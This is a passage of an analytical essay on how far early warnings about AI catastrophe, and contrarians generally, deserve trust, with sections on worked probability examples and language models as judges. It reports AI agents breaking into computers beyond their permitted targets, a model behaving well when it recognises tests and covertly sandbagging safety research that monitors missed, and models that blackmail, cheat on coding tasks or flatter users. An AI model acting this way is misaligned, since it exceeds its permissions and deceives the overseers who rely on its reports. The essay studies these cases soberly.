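Another reader, who had followed Yudkowsky since about 2003, denied that he had ever ruled out approaches like deep learning. According to this reader, Yudkowsky preferred designs that people could prove safe and warned that other methods would be very dangerous if they worked. The 2006 chapter partly supports this. In it, Yudkowsky compares neural networks to alchemy, but he also says that enough computing power could produce AI that nobody understands.

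The list also covers only one dissenter. In December 1998, Yudkowsky was arguing that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied on the Extropians mailing list that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally. Anyone scoring the dissenters as a group has to count Bostrom as right in that exchange and Yudkowsky as wrong.

### Claude as examiner

In August 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed MIRI in the early 2010s and later made grants on AI at Open Philanthropy, tried a quicker way to assess the early claims. He gave Anthropic's Claude four texts from before 2015 and asked how accurate or prescient each seemed, and which of its claims were most clearly false or overconfident. He then told Claude to look for faults in its assessments and correct them.

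According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude judged that Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* were both mostly right about the general form of the problem but mostly wrong about that of the technology. It also judged that some of the drives Omohundro predicted had appeared, although AI systems were not built the way he expected. Claude rated Yudkowsky both the most wrong and the most prescient participant in the fourth text, the 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy.

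Muehlhauser said that he had not vetted the gradings. He also chose the texts, and he gave Claude none by sceptics of the time for comparison. A general warning that things may go wrong can look prescient to a reader who knows what happened next, and sceptical texts might have contained some lucky guesses too. Claude has other weaknesses as a judge. It learned from a great deal of writing about these texts, so it may have repeated a common opinion instead of judging the texts themselves. When it checks its own work, it is likely to miss what it missed the first time. It was also grading a conversation that included Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude.

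Muehlhauser's exercise helps readers find the passages worth reading, but it adds little evidence beyond the passages themselves. Anyone can check the verdict on Yudkowsky's chapter by comparing the chapter's warning about systems nobody understands with its dismissal of large installations. A stronger version of the exercise would have models from several companies assess a mixture of worried and sceptical texts with the names removed, and have people check a sample of the results.

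### The complaint that nothing could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that scoring the doom thesis is a waste of time because it yields no testable predictions. They mainly criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works to automate jobs, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world.

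Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that current training methods produce AI with strange preferences that nobody chose, and that such an AI will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues ask what this theory predicts about the weaker systems that already exist, rather than demanding a murderous superintelligence as evidence. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and it rarely if ever plots against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies trained the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might also be feigning friendliness as part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence.

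Barnett and colleagues are also unconvinced that the bad behaviour listed in the book's online appendix is evidence of alien drives. The list includes models that blackmail people, cheat on coding tasks, flatter users or praise Hitler. People do all of these things, so the list fits a theory that AI picks up human vices at least as well. They reject the book's comparison of training with evolution, which gave people tastes that nobody could have predicted, such as a love of ice cream. Evolution can shape behaviour only through genes, which carry nothing that a person learns in life. Training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they think it resembles bringing up a child, whose values are fairly predictable from the surrounding culture.

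The best reply is that the thesis is a chain of claims, several of which yield predictions about weaker systems. In 2008 Omohundro told an audience that a machine with a harmless goal would break into other computers to pursue it. If agents had become able to hack but had never gone after a computer they had no permission to use, that would have counted against his prediction. Eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, agents at OpenAI did what Omohundro had described.

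Anyone who gives this reply has to count good behaviour as evidence against the thesis, just as they count bad behaviour as evidence for it. Suppose the chance that a new generation of agents will break out of its permitted bounds is 60 per cent under the pessimists' theory and 20 per cent under the optimists'. A break-out then triples the odds in favour of the pessimists. If there is no break-out, those odds halve, because the chance of that result was 40 per cent under the pessimists' theory and 80 per cent under the optimists'. Good behaviour is evidence for neither theory only if it is equally likely under both, and in that case bad behaviour is not evidence either.

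One commenter objected that an AI's preferences need not be alien for it to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. That is true, but it gives up part of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book. If AI takes its motives largely from human writing and feedback, its makers have more influence over those motives than the two writers allow.

Barnett and colleagues expect companies to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by putting versions into use, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI has since followed this approach. After the break-in, it built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, Transformer reports that Astra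 often recognises when it is being tested, so the result may show only that it behaves well when it does. After fixing this fault, OpenAI found that Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research, which OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed.

Nobody can test in advance what will happen once AI is powerful enough to win a conflict with people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome depends on that step, because engineers can learn from mistakes only before it. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is no sharp line, because AI will pass through many stages at which it can resist people in some circumstances but not others. The gradual progress so far favours their view, though it cannot rule out a sudden change later. An untestable claim may still be true, and it would be reckless to ignore a substantial chance of extinction because proof would arrive too late. But near-certainty of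 extinction needs stronger evidence than a prediction about a step nobody has tested.

The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe has not yet been proved right or wrong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

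The claims that have come true should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, but by less than one might expect. Suppose that catastrophe requires four things: AI far surpasses people, it seeks power, its makers fail to give it the aims they intended, and nobody corrects the failure in time. Someone who gave each an even chance in 2008, and treated them as independent, would have put the probability of catastrophe at about 6 per cent. If that person is now sure of the first and gives the second and third 70 per cent each, the probability rises to about 25 per cent. But gradual progress among many companies leaves more time to notice mistakes than a sudden leap by one small project would. If that lowers the fourth from 50 to 25 per cent, the probability falls back to 12 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but an estimate that goes up because of the dissenters' successes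 should also come down because they were wrong about the leap.

Garfinkel imagined someone who announced in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most people would have raised their own estimates, though not to anything like 50 per cent. The forecaster's figure might still have been far too high, even though others had moved towards it.

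## What one successful minority says about trusting others

Many of the people who warned early about AI held other unpopular opinions, on diet, medicine, quantum physics and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Someone who decides they were right about AI may be tempted to trust their other opinions more. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* wrote that the community's contrarians had done so well on AI, cryptocurrency and COVID-19 that they were still worth listening to, and people should probably take their investment advice too.

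### Yudkowsky's correct contrarians

Yudkowsky had made the general case in 2009, in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He thought willingness to state unpopular views was a lasting trait, which he called the c-factor. Someone who believes that explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably more likely than average to believe in homeopathy. But some people disagree with the majority because they weigh evidence well and know which experts to trust. Those habits should help them on other questions, so someone who correctly disagrees with the majority once is more likely to do so again.

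His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Someone who accepts it after learning enough physics and probability theory to see why its supporters call it the simplest account has earned more trust than someone who accepts it because it would be cool if Jesus were Batman in some world.

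Yudkowsky suggested a way to find such people without judging all their arguments. Pollsters would ask ten thousand educated people about a long list of disputed questions, including a few whose answers he considered certain. His examples of certain answers were that there is no God, that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, and that philosophical zombies (beings physically identical to people but with no conscious experience) are impossible. If the people who agreed with him on all three were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in cold fusion, he would look into cold fusion more deeply, though he didn't say he would believe in it. He had never heard of anyone running such a poll, and he mostly preferred to examine the arguments themselves.

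The proposal gives a lot of power to whoever writes the answer key. Commenters pointed out that some physicists who understand the mathematics reject many-worlds. Yudkowsky replied that the key answers have to be true, not easy. But when competent people disagree about an answer, the poll measures agreement with whoever wrote the key. If that person is wrong, everyone who shares the mistake gets top marks. Natural selection would be a safer test question, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would separate good contrarians from the rest. Another commenter noted that publishing the key lets people copy the answers. AI catastrophe cannot go on the key, because nobody knows yet whether it will happen.

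It is also unclear how far skill in one subject carries over to another. Yudkowsky admitted that his three test questions are more like one another than like the science of diet. All three reward abstract reasoning, and someone who excels at that may be hopeless at reading a clinical trial. Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments give Yudkowsky some support, since the people who did best in one year tended to stay near the top in the next, on questions about many countries and subjects. But they had shown their skill on many questions with recorded probabilities rather than through one famous success.

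### Why a striking success can be a bad sign

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that one bold success may even count against a forecaster. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) compares their formal model of forecasting with two laboratory experiments and with forecasts that professionals gave the *Wall Street Journal*. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes the data as three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The people who had a big success by defying the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period.

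One forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to stay low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, this happens because extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one, while people who overreact to a single sign often do. Suppose, hypothetically, that a crash comes one year in 20. Fifty careful forecasters each predict a crash in 20 per cent of crash years and 1 per cent of other years. Fifty excitable forecasters each predict one in 60 per cent of crash years and 50 per cent of other years. When a crash comes, about 30 excitable forecasters and 10 careful ones will have predicted it, so three-quarters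 of those who become famous for predicting it are excitable. Yet only 6 per cent of the excitable forecasters' crash predictions come true, compared with 51 per cent of the careful forecasters'.

Denrell's conclusion that a successful bold prediction is no guide to competence is too strong for the warnings about AI. An inflation forecast is a number that proves right or wrong within months, whereas Wiener and Bostrom published reasons that anyone could examine before the outcome was known. The study gives good reason not to trust people merely because they were right, but it doesn't settle whether good reasoning is grounds for trust.

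### What one success is worth

Success also gets attention in a way that failure does not. Imagine 200 small groups, each warning of a different neglected danger, and each with a 1 per cent chance of a striking success by luck alone. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87 per cent. Journalists will write about that group and forget the other 199. The existence of one vindicated group is therefore very weak evidence that such groups have any special insight. (These figures, like the others in the worked examples here, are illustrative.)

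A listener may still reasonably trust the successful group somewhat more than before. How much more depends on how often claims of that kind turn out true (the base rate) and how much groups differ in skill. Suppose the listener expects a typical group to be right 5 per cent of the time but doesn't know how good this one is. A common way to represent this is a Beta(1,19) distribution, which treats the group as if it had already been right once and wrong 19 times. One real success makes that two right out of 21, so the estimate rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5, and the group's next claim is still probably wrong.

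Other distributions have the same average of 5 per cent but give very different results.

| What the listener assumes about such groups | Distribution | Estimate after one hit |
|---|---|---|
| They are all about equally good | Beta(10,190) | 5.5 per cent |
| They differ moderately | Beta(1,19) | 9.5 per cent |
| Most are nearly always wrong and a few are very good | Beta(0.1,1.9) | 37 per cent |

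Yudkowsky's argument depends on something like the bottom row, where a hit is a strong sign of belonging to the talented few. But on that assumption, misses are also important evidence. Three misses lower the 37 per cent to 18, and Garfinkel found at least that many in Yudkowsky's early forecasts. A supporter who counts the hit but not the misses gets a number that is not justified under any distribution.

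### Features of the warning

Facts about a warning can be better evidence than the record of the person giving it. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 warnings are true, and that 80 per cent of the true ones but only 20 per cent of the false ones have survived a serious attempt by independent specialists to refute them. Suppose also that a smaller version of the disaster has already happened for 80 per cent of the true warnings and 20 per cent of the false ones, and that the two features are independent within each group.

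| Warnings | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5 per cent |
| With one feature | 40 | 190 | 17 per cent |
| With both | 32 | 38 | 46 per cent |

One such feature raises the chance that the warning is correct to 17 per cent, which is more than a past success does on the Beta(1,19) assumption. Two features raise it close to an even chance if they are independent. If every warning with the first feature also has the second, finding the second leaves the figure at 17 per cent. "The author has technical training" and "the author uses data" probably overlap in this way.

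A warning with a 17 per cent chance of being true may deserve an investigation, even though it is probably false and nobody should believe it. Suppose precautions would cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the warning is true. Buying them at once would save about $17 million on average, which is less than they cost. An inquiry that settled the question would allow precautions to be bought only when the warning was true, for a net gain of $80 million each time. That is worth about $14 million on average, far more than the cost of a $1 million inquiry. Checking only the 230 warnings with the feature would also catch 40 of the 50 true ones, for less than a quarter of the cost of checking every warning.

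Research can change the estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but it can't settle the question, so its value is smaller relative to the stakes. Large stakes also don't replace evidence. If they did, the listener would have to investigate whoever described the biggest disaster, which was Matthews's complaint about the 10<sup>52</sup> future people.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

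In 2017 Richard Clarke, who had run counter-terrorism at the White House, and R. P. Eddy, a former director at the National Security Council, published *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, a book about recognising true warnings. The title refers to the prophetess of Greek myth whom the gods condemned to be right and ignored. Clarke summarised the book in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an article in The Pennsylvania Gazette. Ivor van Heerden of Louisiana State University had modelled storm surges and concluded, well before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, that the New Orleans levees could not withstand a storm that strong. A Boston accountant had warned about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, a Japanese seismologist about the Fukushima nuclear plant, and an American diplomat about the rise of ISIS.

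Clarke and Eddy used these cases to develop what they call the Cassandra coefficient. According to Big Think, it has four parts: the person who warns, the decision-makers who hear the warning, the event predicted, and the critics. Garber (2017), in a review also titled *Warnings*, counts 24 factors. Decision-makers may dismiss an event because it has never happened before, lack the expertise to follow the evidence, or each assume that someone else is responsible. The person warning may have an off-putting personality. Clarke and Eddy leave it to the analyst to judge how to combine the factors, rather than offering a formula.

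Clarke and Eddy then looked for unheeded warnings in the present, and listed AI alongside pandemics, rising seas, nuclear winter, asteroids, gene editing and the Internet of Things. In a commentary for GeekWire, they asked whether Yudkowsky was "a modern-day Cassandra". He told them that superintelligence could be five, forty or sixty years away, and that by the time anyone knew, it would be too late to act. Two national security officials were therefore bringing AI to policymakers' attention six years before the Bletchley Park summit. A pandemic arrived within three years, though experts had been predicting one for decades.

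The book's method has a serious weakness, because Clarke and Eddy started from warnings they knew had come true. Such cases can show how often true warnings have a feature (the 80 per cent in the example above), but not how often false warnings have it, and judging a new warning requires both. People who wrongly predict an unprecedented disaster are also told that it has never happened before. If 80 per cent of true warnings and 80 per cent of false ones share a feature, finding it in a warning leaves the probability that the warning is true at 5 per cent. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a newspaper article that described the morning habits of 300 high achievers. Readers could not learn from it whether getting up early helps, because it did not cover the mornings of people who achieved little.

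A reader of The Pennsylvania Gazette made a similar objection to Clarke. The reader said he could start a blog for every major city in the world, forecast an economic collapse in each, and be right about a few, but that nobody should then call him a genius.

*Book review* (2018), on the blog Bayesian Investor, applies the coefficient to real cases. The reviewer makes a living largely by picking companies to invest in, and ignores most warnings about them because the correct ones look too much like the mistaken ones. The reviewer rated the Madoff case, which the book counts as a success, high for the person warning, moderate for the decision-makers, and low for both the warning and the critics. On that basis, the reviewer would have given the case somewhat low priority. For several other warnings, the answer was "a firm 'maybe'". The reviewer also found that the book exaggerated expert agreement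 about AI by claiming that nearly every expert expected an intelligence explosion within seventy years, when fewer than half did.

The book contains one useful comparison. Many people had warned that Japan's tsunami defences ignored evidence from a great wave in the year 869. Officials believed at least one of them, and as a result one nuclear site had adequate protection. The only difference the reviewer could find was that the person they believed seemed more confident, or perhaps louder, than the others. Confidence and loudness help a warning get heard, but they don't show that it is right, since a crank may have both.

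Clarke suggested a more promising test in a talk reported by MIT News. He said that people with a real warning give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong. A listener can at least check this before the disaster. To find out how well the test works, someone would have to collect old warnings without knowing how they turned out, record who had asked to be proved wrong and what the experts replied, and only then look up the outcomes.

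Clarke and Eddy also want a small National Warning Office in the White House to look for dangers that no part of government is handling. The reviewer thought the office was cheap enough to be worth trying but doubted it would make much difference. Such an office fits the arithmetic better than the coefficient does, because its staff could investigate many warnings without having to believe any of them.

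### The Extropians

Yudkowsky found some of his first readers on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle whose other predictions we can also examine. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) describes them as techno-optimist, libertarian transhumanists and names Bostrom, Hanson and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler among the prominent members. Tabarrok was constantly surprised by how much of today's argument about AI they had already had in 1996. The group also included Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Nick Szabo, whom he considers the likely candidates for Bitcoin's anonymous inventor.

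In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive, among them unlimited lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. Drexler's estimates were the least accurate. He expected that by 2026 people would have machines able to assemble almost anything atom by atom, would be reviving the frozen dead and copying minds into computers, and would have moved a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. But in 1986, when hardly anyone imagined a global hypertext system, he had predicted that one would exist within a decade, and the World Wide Web appeared in that time. An investor who trusted him on nanotechnology because he had been right about the Web would have lost money.

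The Extropians' success on AI and their failure on nanotechnology may have the same cause. People who expect every technology to arrive soon and change everything will be early believers in whichever one does, just as forecasters who predict a crash every other year will be early to predict a real one. This explains why the Extropians expected powerful AI, but not the concern that it would be dangerous. That concern went against their optimism about technology, and Yudkowsky had to give up a cherished plan to accept it.

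Other futurists have done badly too. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu used Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results, and checked predictions old enough to score. All had poor records, and only 7 per cent of Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate. *Futurism's Track Record* is more favourable. It finds that futurists have judged what is technically feasible better than educated common sense did, but have often expected it too soon. The early claims about AI fit that pattern well. A listener could therefore give some weight to futurists' views on whether something can be done, but very little to their predictions of when it will happen.

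### Two calls on COVID-19

Members of LessWrong and nearby communities often cite COVID-19 as their other great success. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the case most forcefully in *On "armchair epidemiology"*, where he wrote in capital letters that federal health agencies were negligent and that people should listen to "contrarian, rationalist nerds" and technology tycoons. He named Hanson, Yudkowsky and Bill Gates, but excluded Elon Musk.

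Judging by the dates, LessWrong was less early on covid-19 than its reputation suggests. On 2 February 2020 the *New York Times* reported that many leading specialists thought a pandemic likely. On 25 February the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention told the public to prepare for severe disruption, and San Francisco declared an emergency. LessWrong's most prominent call to prepare appeared on 28 February, according to *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*, which calls the community's reputation for being early a myth. Critics said the post had picked dates that suited its argument, and individuals did better than the site as a whole. *Experts shmexperts* (2020) shows that Hanson realised in the first half of February that the virus would spread widely. But epidemiologists at Imperial College London had estimated by 25 January that each infected person passed the virus to 2.6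 others.

The warning was correct and came earlier than many politicians' warnings, but it hardly counts as dissent from the specialists of the day. Anyone following them would have heard it at least as soon. The contrarians may still have helped the warning reach the government. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, credited the community with convincing him that the government's policy had to change. A commenter replied that this shows whom Cummings was reading, not who had the best insight. More than 200 scientists were publicly demanding tougher measures by 14 March, nine days before the lockdown.

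Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher who belonged to the effective altruism movement, thought many of its members had seen the danger well before most people, but he was much harsher about their reasoning. He said some of those who attacked the British government's early policy were right "in the way that stopped clocks are right". They had ignored the considerations that specialists were struggling with, or had slowly rediscovered methods that were in most textbooks. He noticed that the more people knew about epidemiology, the less they thought of the movement's discussions.

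In December 2020, Zvi Mowshowitz warned on LessWrong that a more infectious variant from England could cause a fourth wave in the United States, probably peaking between March and May 2021 and large enough to infect far more people than herd immunity required. The variant did spread faster, but the wave did not come. In late April the country had 50,000 to 60,000 new cases a day, a fifth to a quarter of the winter level. Mowshowitz's post was one of the site's most popular on the virus. One reader downvoted it at once and gave a fourth wave about the lowest probability that anyone had entered. Someone deciding whether to trust LessWrong would have had to choose between Mowshowitz and that reader.

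*How we failed*, a later look at the community's mistakes, calls one of them "inverse gullibility". Many large institutions had performed badly, so ignoring their announcements worked well for a while, but some people carried the habit too far. The community was also slow to return to fairly safe outdoor activities, even after vaccination. Its earlier success in distrusting the authorities seems to have made it harder for the community to notice when official advice was correct.

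### Why contrarian views spread

*Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes how a reader of the same blogs stopped believing much of what they contained. The writer had taken seriously Hanson's view that medicine does little for health, Bryan Caplan's that education teaches little of use, Alexey Guzey's that people overrate sleep, and the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. On closer study, the argument for each seemed to fail. The writer once thought a laboratory leak twice as likely as not, but came to think it far less plausible than a natural origin. On medicine, the writer would now bet nine to one against Hanson.

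The essay's explanation is that contrarian views catch on for reasons unrelated to their truth. A clever attack on something people value, such as education, is more fun to read than a careful review showing that it works after all. Austrian economics, a school outside the mainstream, has many devoted bloggers, but almost nobody cares enough to run a blog against it. People who learn about a subject from blogs therefore read the dissenters' best advocates and hardly any of their best opponents. The writer had pictured those opponents as timid bureaucrats, but later found that some were obsessive researchers who had spent far longer on the subject.

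But the writer's conclusion rests on a few memorable cases, some of which are still disputed. Several commenters thought the essay had misread Hanson, who they said doubts the value of extra medical spending, not of medicine in general. Another commenter pointed out a bias against contrarians. When contrarians are right and argue well, they convince people, and their view stops being contrarian. Distrust of small psychology studies, for example, was once a dissenting view and is now ordinary caution. A list of today's contrarian opinions leaves out such successes, and Clarke and Eddy's list of vindicated warnings leaves out the failures, so neither list can show how often dissenters are right.

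### Room for unlikely theories

One commenter on the essay defended contrarians as a society's explorers, who check alternatives while everyone else uses what already works. The philosopher of science Philip Kitcher had given a more precise version of this idea in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). He argued that the best way for a scientific community to divide its work may differ from how its members would divide it if each pursued the theory most likely to be true.

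In a simple example, ten teams are working on a problem, and everyone agrees that theory A has an 80 per cent chance of being right and theory B a 20 per cent chance. Each team working on the right theory has an even chance of proving it, independently of the others. If all ten work on A, the field solves the problem about 80 per cent of the time. Moving one team to B raises that to about 90 per cent, because the tenth team added almost nothing on A. The best division is six teams on A and four on B, which succeeds 97.5 per cent of the time, even though the four teams on B agree with everyone else that their theory is probably false.

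Kitcher also saw that wanting credit can lead scientists to do what is good for their field. If all ten teams work on A and are equally likely to get the credit, each has about an 8 per cent chance of it. A team that works alone on B has a 10 per cent chance, so an ambitious scientist has a selfish reason to switch. Geology benefited in this way from the few who kept working on continental drift. Machine learning had thousands of researchers by 2015 and could have spared several dozen to study loss of control, even if all of them had thought it unlikely.

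The argument applies only to research, where a wrong theory mostly wastes time and money. It doesn't justify acting on a theory before anyone has tested it, as the Indian government did when it sterilised millions of people. It also doesn't justify pursuing every dissenting theory. If theory B had a one in a thousand chance of being right, the tenth team would do more good by working on the same theory as the other nine.

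## Whether AI systems can recognise a correct dissenting idea

In 2005 a newcomer had few ways to judge the argument that AI might cause a catastrophe. Most experts who had come across it dismissed it, and Yudkowsky, who had written more about it than almost anyone, had no university degree. A newcomer today would probably paste the argument into a chatbot. If a capable language model had existed in 2005, it might have followed the reasoning and found it sound, or it might have repeated the experts' view, depending largely on whether anyone could check the idea.

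### Proofs and calculations

An outsider with a mathematical proof is in a strong position, because a reader or a program can check each step regardless of who wrote it. AI has made that position stronger. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, sometimes for people with no formal training in the subject.

The researchers' own test was in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied 50 unpublished problems that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less, with answers that nobody could guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with access to the web, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The researchers graded only the final answers, so the model's reputation didn't matter, and anyone who doubted a result could redo the calculation.

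In these problems, a physicist applies known methods to extend a known result. As Chandra and colleagues point out, someone must first build a theory, choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. Models do worse at those stages. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) sorts the failures in 168 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at open-ended research. Few came from mistakes in the physics itself. More often, the model missed the key papers, struggled to explain why the project was worth doing, or lacked physical intuition. Judging a strange new idea depends more on those abilities than on accurate algebra.

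Parts of the argument about AI can be checked in the same way. Anyone can confirm that Yudkowsky's chain of improvements grows without limit once *k* exceeds one. But no calculation could have shown in 2005 whether *k* would exceed one, or what goals a very capable machine would have.

### Asking today's models

Current models estimate a substantial risk of AI catastrophe. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models from 33 developers one of the AI Impacts survey questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 10 per cent. Nine-tenths of the models gave estimates between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, while nine-tenths of the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave estimates between 0 and 70 per cent. In 88 per cent of their answers,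 the models named loss of control over AI, the dissenters' main worry, as the most likely cause.

This is weak evidence that a model can recognise a good argument, because these models learned from two decades of text in which people gradually took the dissenters more seriously. Claude had the same advantage when it graded early writings for Luke Muehlhauser's *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026). Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including the published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate. If the models were working the answer out from the arguments, more time should probably have changed some of their estimates.

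One result fits less well with the idea that models echo published estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7 per cent among the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. The expensive models might understand the danger better, or they might have absorbed more of what worried people write. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to find out. Until someone does that, a person who asks five chatbots and gets five answers near 10 per cent should not count them as five independent opinions.

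### Old disputes with the names removed

Another way to separate a model's judgement from its memory is to disguise a dispute whose outcome it knows. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small test of this kind on an open model with 20 billion parameters. The model saw two rival accounts and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the evidence.

Three of the disputes were real. The first was over whether distant supernovae look fainter than expected because the expansion of the universe is speeding up or because dust dims them. The second was between Einstein and Hendrik Lorentz, who had much the same equations, though Lorentz kept an undetectable aether. The third began in 1984, when Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported an alloy, now called a quasicrystal, whose atoms were arranged in a way that the rules of crystallography forbade. Linus Pauling, who had won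 two Nobel prizes, replied that it was only ordinary crystals grown together at angles, or "twinning". Shechtman was right, so anyone who deferred to Pauling because he was more eminent would have been wrong. The researchers made up two more disputes as controls.

They ran each dispute 12 times in each of three versions. The first used the real names. The second replaced every identifying term but kept the figures on how well each account fitted the data. The third replaced the terms and also left out those figures. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

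| Dispute | Real names | Names hidden | Names and figures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67 per cent | 42 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Relativity or the aether | 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Quasicrystals or twinning | 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two invented disputes | 83 per cent | 25 per cent | 38 per cent |
| All 60 trials | 87 per cent | 48 per cent | 53 per cent |

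The model's correct answers seem to have depended on recall of which side had won. It still got relativity right when names were hidden, but only because the algebra is recognisable under any labels. In the other 48 trials with hidden names, it was right 17 times, fewer than the 24 expected by chance.

But the invented disputes don't fit this explanation, because they had no winner for the model to remember, yet its score on them fell even further when the names were removed. Replacing the terms may have made the accounts harder to understand. According to the paper, new names alone can change how well models do school arithmetic. The test also covers only five disputes and one modest model, far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, and identifying a reinterpretation isn't quite the same as identifying the truth. The test gives an outsider reason to worry that models favour known winners, but it doesn't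 show that the best models do.

### Surprise

A language model can also measure how unexpected a text is, without giving an opinion on the idea in it, because it assigns a probability to each next word. This measure is called perplexity. If the words of a text have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>. For example, if every word has a one-in-twenty chance, the perplexity is 20.

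Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured the perplexity of more than 2 million papers with five open models. The papers came out just after each model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. Replacing words with synonyms changed the scores only a little, which suggests that perplexity measures more than style.

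Papers that won awards or appeared on magazines' year-end lists of breakthroughs had higher perplexity than others. Reviewers disagreed more about surprising (high-perplexity) papers, and journals were more likely to accept them unusually quickly or unusually slowly. The most surprising papers were over-represented among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, and they got fewer citations in the short term. In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited.

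A funder could therefore use high perplexity to pick unusual papers out of a large pile for a second look, which could help outsiders, but would still have to find out which papers were good. Among 8,005 conference papers, the correlation between perplexity and average rating was as low as 0.03 for one model, so perplexity accounted for about a thousandth of the variation in ratings. Crank theories would also surprise a model, but most never reach a journal, conference or paper archive, as everything in the study had. It is also unclear which way the result points for the early writing on AI catastrophe, because much of it was closer to philosophy than to experimental science.

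### The author's name and university

Many researchers already use models to help review papers, so bias in a model's ratings can affect an outsider directly. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten recent papers from a leading American journal. They labelled each copy with one of 40 invented author names and one of four real universities, two prestigious (Harvard and Stanford) and two less so (Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus). They asked for five kinds of judgement, repeated every combination 50 times and included some anonymous copies, collecting 402,500 responses in total.

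When the model acted as editor, it scored a paper's quality about 1 per cent lower if the author was at a less prestigious university. When it acted as reviewer, such an affiliation raised the share of recommendations to reject from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, though this result is statistically fragile. Naming an author cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, so by these figures a paper from a less prestigious university, such as Bridgewater State, still did better than an anonymous one.

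These effects are small, but the study probably understates the penalty someone like Yudkowsky would have faced. Every invented author had a university affiliation, and the papers were good enough that a leading journal had published them. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to be at least as large for papers nearer the borderline. They recommend hiding names from the model, which is easier than hiding them from people because the model sees only the text it receives. But GPT-4o-mini had worked out who had really written six of the ten papers without being given their names, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts to prevent this.

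An outsider learns very little from a model's high score if the model tends to rate papers too highly, since a bad paper might have got one too. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models' ratings of 898 machine learning papers with those of human reviewers. Many of the models overrated the weaker papers. On one conference's ten-point scale, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored papers 1.81 points above the human reviewers on average, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points below.

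### Reading the consensus

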